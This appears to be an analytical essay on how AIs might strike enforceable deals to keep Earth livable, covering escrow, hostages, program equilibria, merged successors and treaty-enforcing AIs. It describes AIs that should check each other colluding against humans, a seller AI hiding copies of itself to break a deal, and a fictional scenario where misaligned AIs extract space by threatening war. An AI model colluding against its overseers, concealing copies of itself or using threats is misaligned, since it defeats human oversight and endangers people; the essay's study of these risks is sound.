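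It is hard to find someone suitable to hold the deposit. The holder must be strong enough to refuse when the seller demands its factories back, and honest enough not to keep them. A holder with ten deposits of 100 each could gain 1,000 by keeping them all. A rival seller would be strong enough, but it would gain by accusing the depositor of cheating. The parties could agree that the holder must destroy a forfeited deposit, so that it couldn't keep the factories, though a rival would still benefit from weakening a competitor.

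The friendly AIs could use a deposit to guarantee the last payment, which would stop the deal from unravelling. This works for energy and factories they already own, but Forethought points out that escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet, so they couldn't deposit distant galaxies.

The two sides could also do without a third party if each gave the other a hostage, meaning an asset the other could destroy. The best hostage is something its owner values highly and the other side has no use for, because then the holder isn't tempted to keep it. In a sense, the sellers already have the Earth as a hostage, since the friendly AIs care about it and the sellers don't. If the friendly AIs stop paying, the sellers can ruin it. The friendly AIs still need a hostage from the sellers. A seller could build some of its factories where the friendly AIs could wreck them, which takes far less strength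 than capturing them. But it would have to leave those factories undefended, and the other nine sellers might wreck them first.

### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might be able to bind themselves in ways people can't. In a 2004 paper, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which a player that defects gains 1 and makes the other lose 2. Ordinarily, both players would defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

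Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player that submits any other program makes the opponent's program defect and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), this program goes back to 1984. Its weakness is that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

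*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. Each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps this from being circular. Under the theorem, if you can prove "a proof of X would make X true", you can prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of X, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. By the theorem, a proof of X therefore exists, and the programs find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

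For Earth, the seller's program would hold back if it could prove that the buyer's would pay, and the buyer's would pay if it could prove that the seller's would hold back. Neither could exploit the other as long as the proofs were sound. But the game assumes that players can't interfere with their programs after submitting them. If the seller could switch off its program halfway through the year, the buyer's program could not prove that the seller would hold back for the rest of it. The programs would therefore have to control the factories for as long as Earth needed protecting.

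They also need to see each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency a strong assumption, since an AI may know little more about another than which company made it. In the paper's experiments with partial information, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger, because AIs that are supposed to check one another for humans might cooperate against the humans instead. But it also gives the friendly AIs a reason to ask for as much openness as the sellers will accept.

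### Merging, or building a successor

Wei Dai, who writes about how AIs might coordinate, has suggested that two AIs could both adopt the same compromise goals, in a way each can verify. Or they could jointly build a successor with those goals and give it all their resources. An AI with the compromise goals would have no reason to break the deal, because it would want both parts of it.

The merged AI could keep Earth livable even if the compromise gave the friendly AIs' goal very little weight. Suppose it gives a weight of w to keeping Earth livable and 1 − w to the share of all resources that it spends on the seller's goals. If sparing Earth takes a billionth of those resources, the merged AI will spare it whenever w is more than about a billionth. If sparing Earth took 5.6%, w would have to be at least 5.3%, which is more than the friendly AIs could expect with 1% of the wealth.

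One reader doubted that an AI's goals would be separate enough from the rest of its neural network to combine with another AI's. He added that AIs may find it harder to coordinate than people do, because a program that can copy itself anywhere can break a promise and hide. Dai replied that AIs with separable goals could merge and might therefore outcompete the others. Nobody knows whether AIs with separable goals would be as capable in other ways.

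Hidden copies seem the more serious problem. Before handing over its factories, a seller could conceal a copy of itself with a thousandth of its industry. If that industry doubled every year, in ten years the copy would have about as much as the seller has today. The handover is also risky, because whoever goes second could take what the first has given up without handing over what it promised in return.

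The 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project describes a joint successor in detail. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, threaten a war they would probably lose. A friendlier AI, Elara-3, dreads the deaths a war would cause, so it agrees to give them three quarters of space, and they leave Earth alone. The three then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms treaty and their secret division of space. The scenario is fiction, so its happy ending isn't evidence that a joint successor would work.

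The most useful part of the story is the period between signing the treaty and being able to enforce it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, and hope that less than 5% of the total is hidden. Then they fit the servers with devices that show whether anyone is training an AI, allow fast cables again, and bring the data centres back online gradually as the new chips arrive. Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep war plans ready in case the treaty collapses. Even at the end, the three aren't entirely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it.

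A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* seriously proposed something similar, that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence aligned to "the good". Expanding AIs wouldn't agree to that goal, but they might accept a narrower one, such as enforcing a contract.

### Would the contracts be iron-clad?

Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, claim that superintelligence "could enable iron-clad contracts", so that the parties wouldn't need to trust each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also published by Forethought and written by MacAskill, explains how. The parties train an AI to enforce their treaty and keep copies of it in so many places that nobody can destroy them all. They also make sure that every police and military AI on both sides will obey the treaty. As the police and military AIs learn and change, the parties reload the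 original enforcer to check that those AIs are still loyal. MacAskill compares reloading the enforcer to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

He says the plan depends on future methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights, which would make it possible "in principle at least". The inspectors would also need to know about every factory, because the expanding AIs could turn almost any of them into an arms factory.

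An enforcer also needs enough power to punish the parties. If all thirteen AIs in the example gave it a tenth of what they own, it would be slightly stronger than any one seller but much weaker than two together. It would need about a third of all resources to match five sellers acting together, and about half to match all ten. An enforcer with half of all resources would be close to the kind of ruler that paid restraint was meant to make unnecessary.

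Whoever controls such an enforcer controls everyone else. If one seller could secretly update its code, that seller would have won the race without a fight. If nobody could update it, a mistake in its goals or a bad definition of a livable Earth would be permanent. Forethought's paper on early agreements suggests giving them an expiry date, which would limit the damage from a mistake. For Earth, though, an expiry date would bring back the problem of the last payment, unless the sellers had lost interest in the planet by then.

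The enforcer's successors could become harder to check over time. The original enforcer may understand its first replacement well but could be unable to properly check the hundredth. Each version could instead check only the next one, but then small errors might add up. The AIs being paid will also be redesigning themselves, and their later versions may have goals that the versions that signed the agreement never had.

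A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals throughout history. MacAskill would presumably answer that those parties had no way to bind themselves. That seems right, but that answer applies only once the enforcer is running. Until then, the AIs building it have to rely on instalments, deposits and the fear of retaliation. A seller that expects the enforcer to stop it from ever breaking the agreement has its best chance to do so just before the enforcer starts running.

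The agreement may not have to last forever. MacAskill thinks that star systems could be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, each AI could keep whatever it had settled, shifts in power would matter less, and a seller with its own stars would gain little from the Earth's surface. But he also notes that castles and trenches protected their defenders only until attackers found a way past them.
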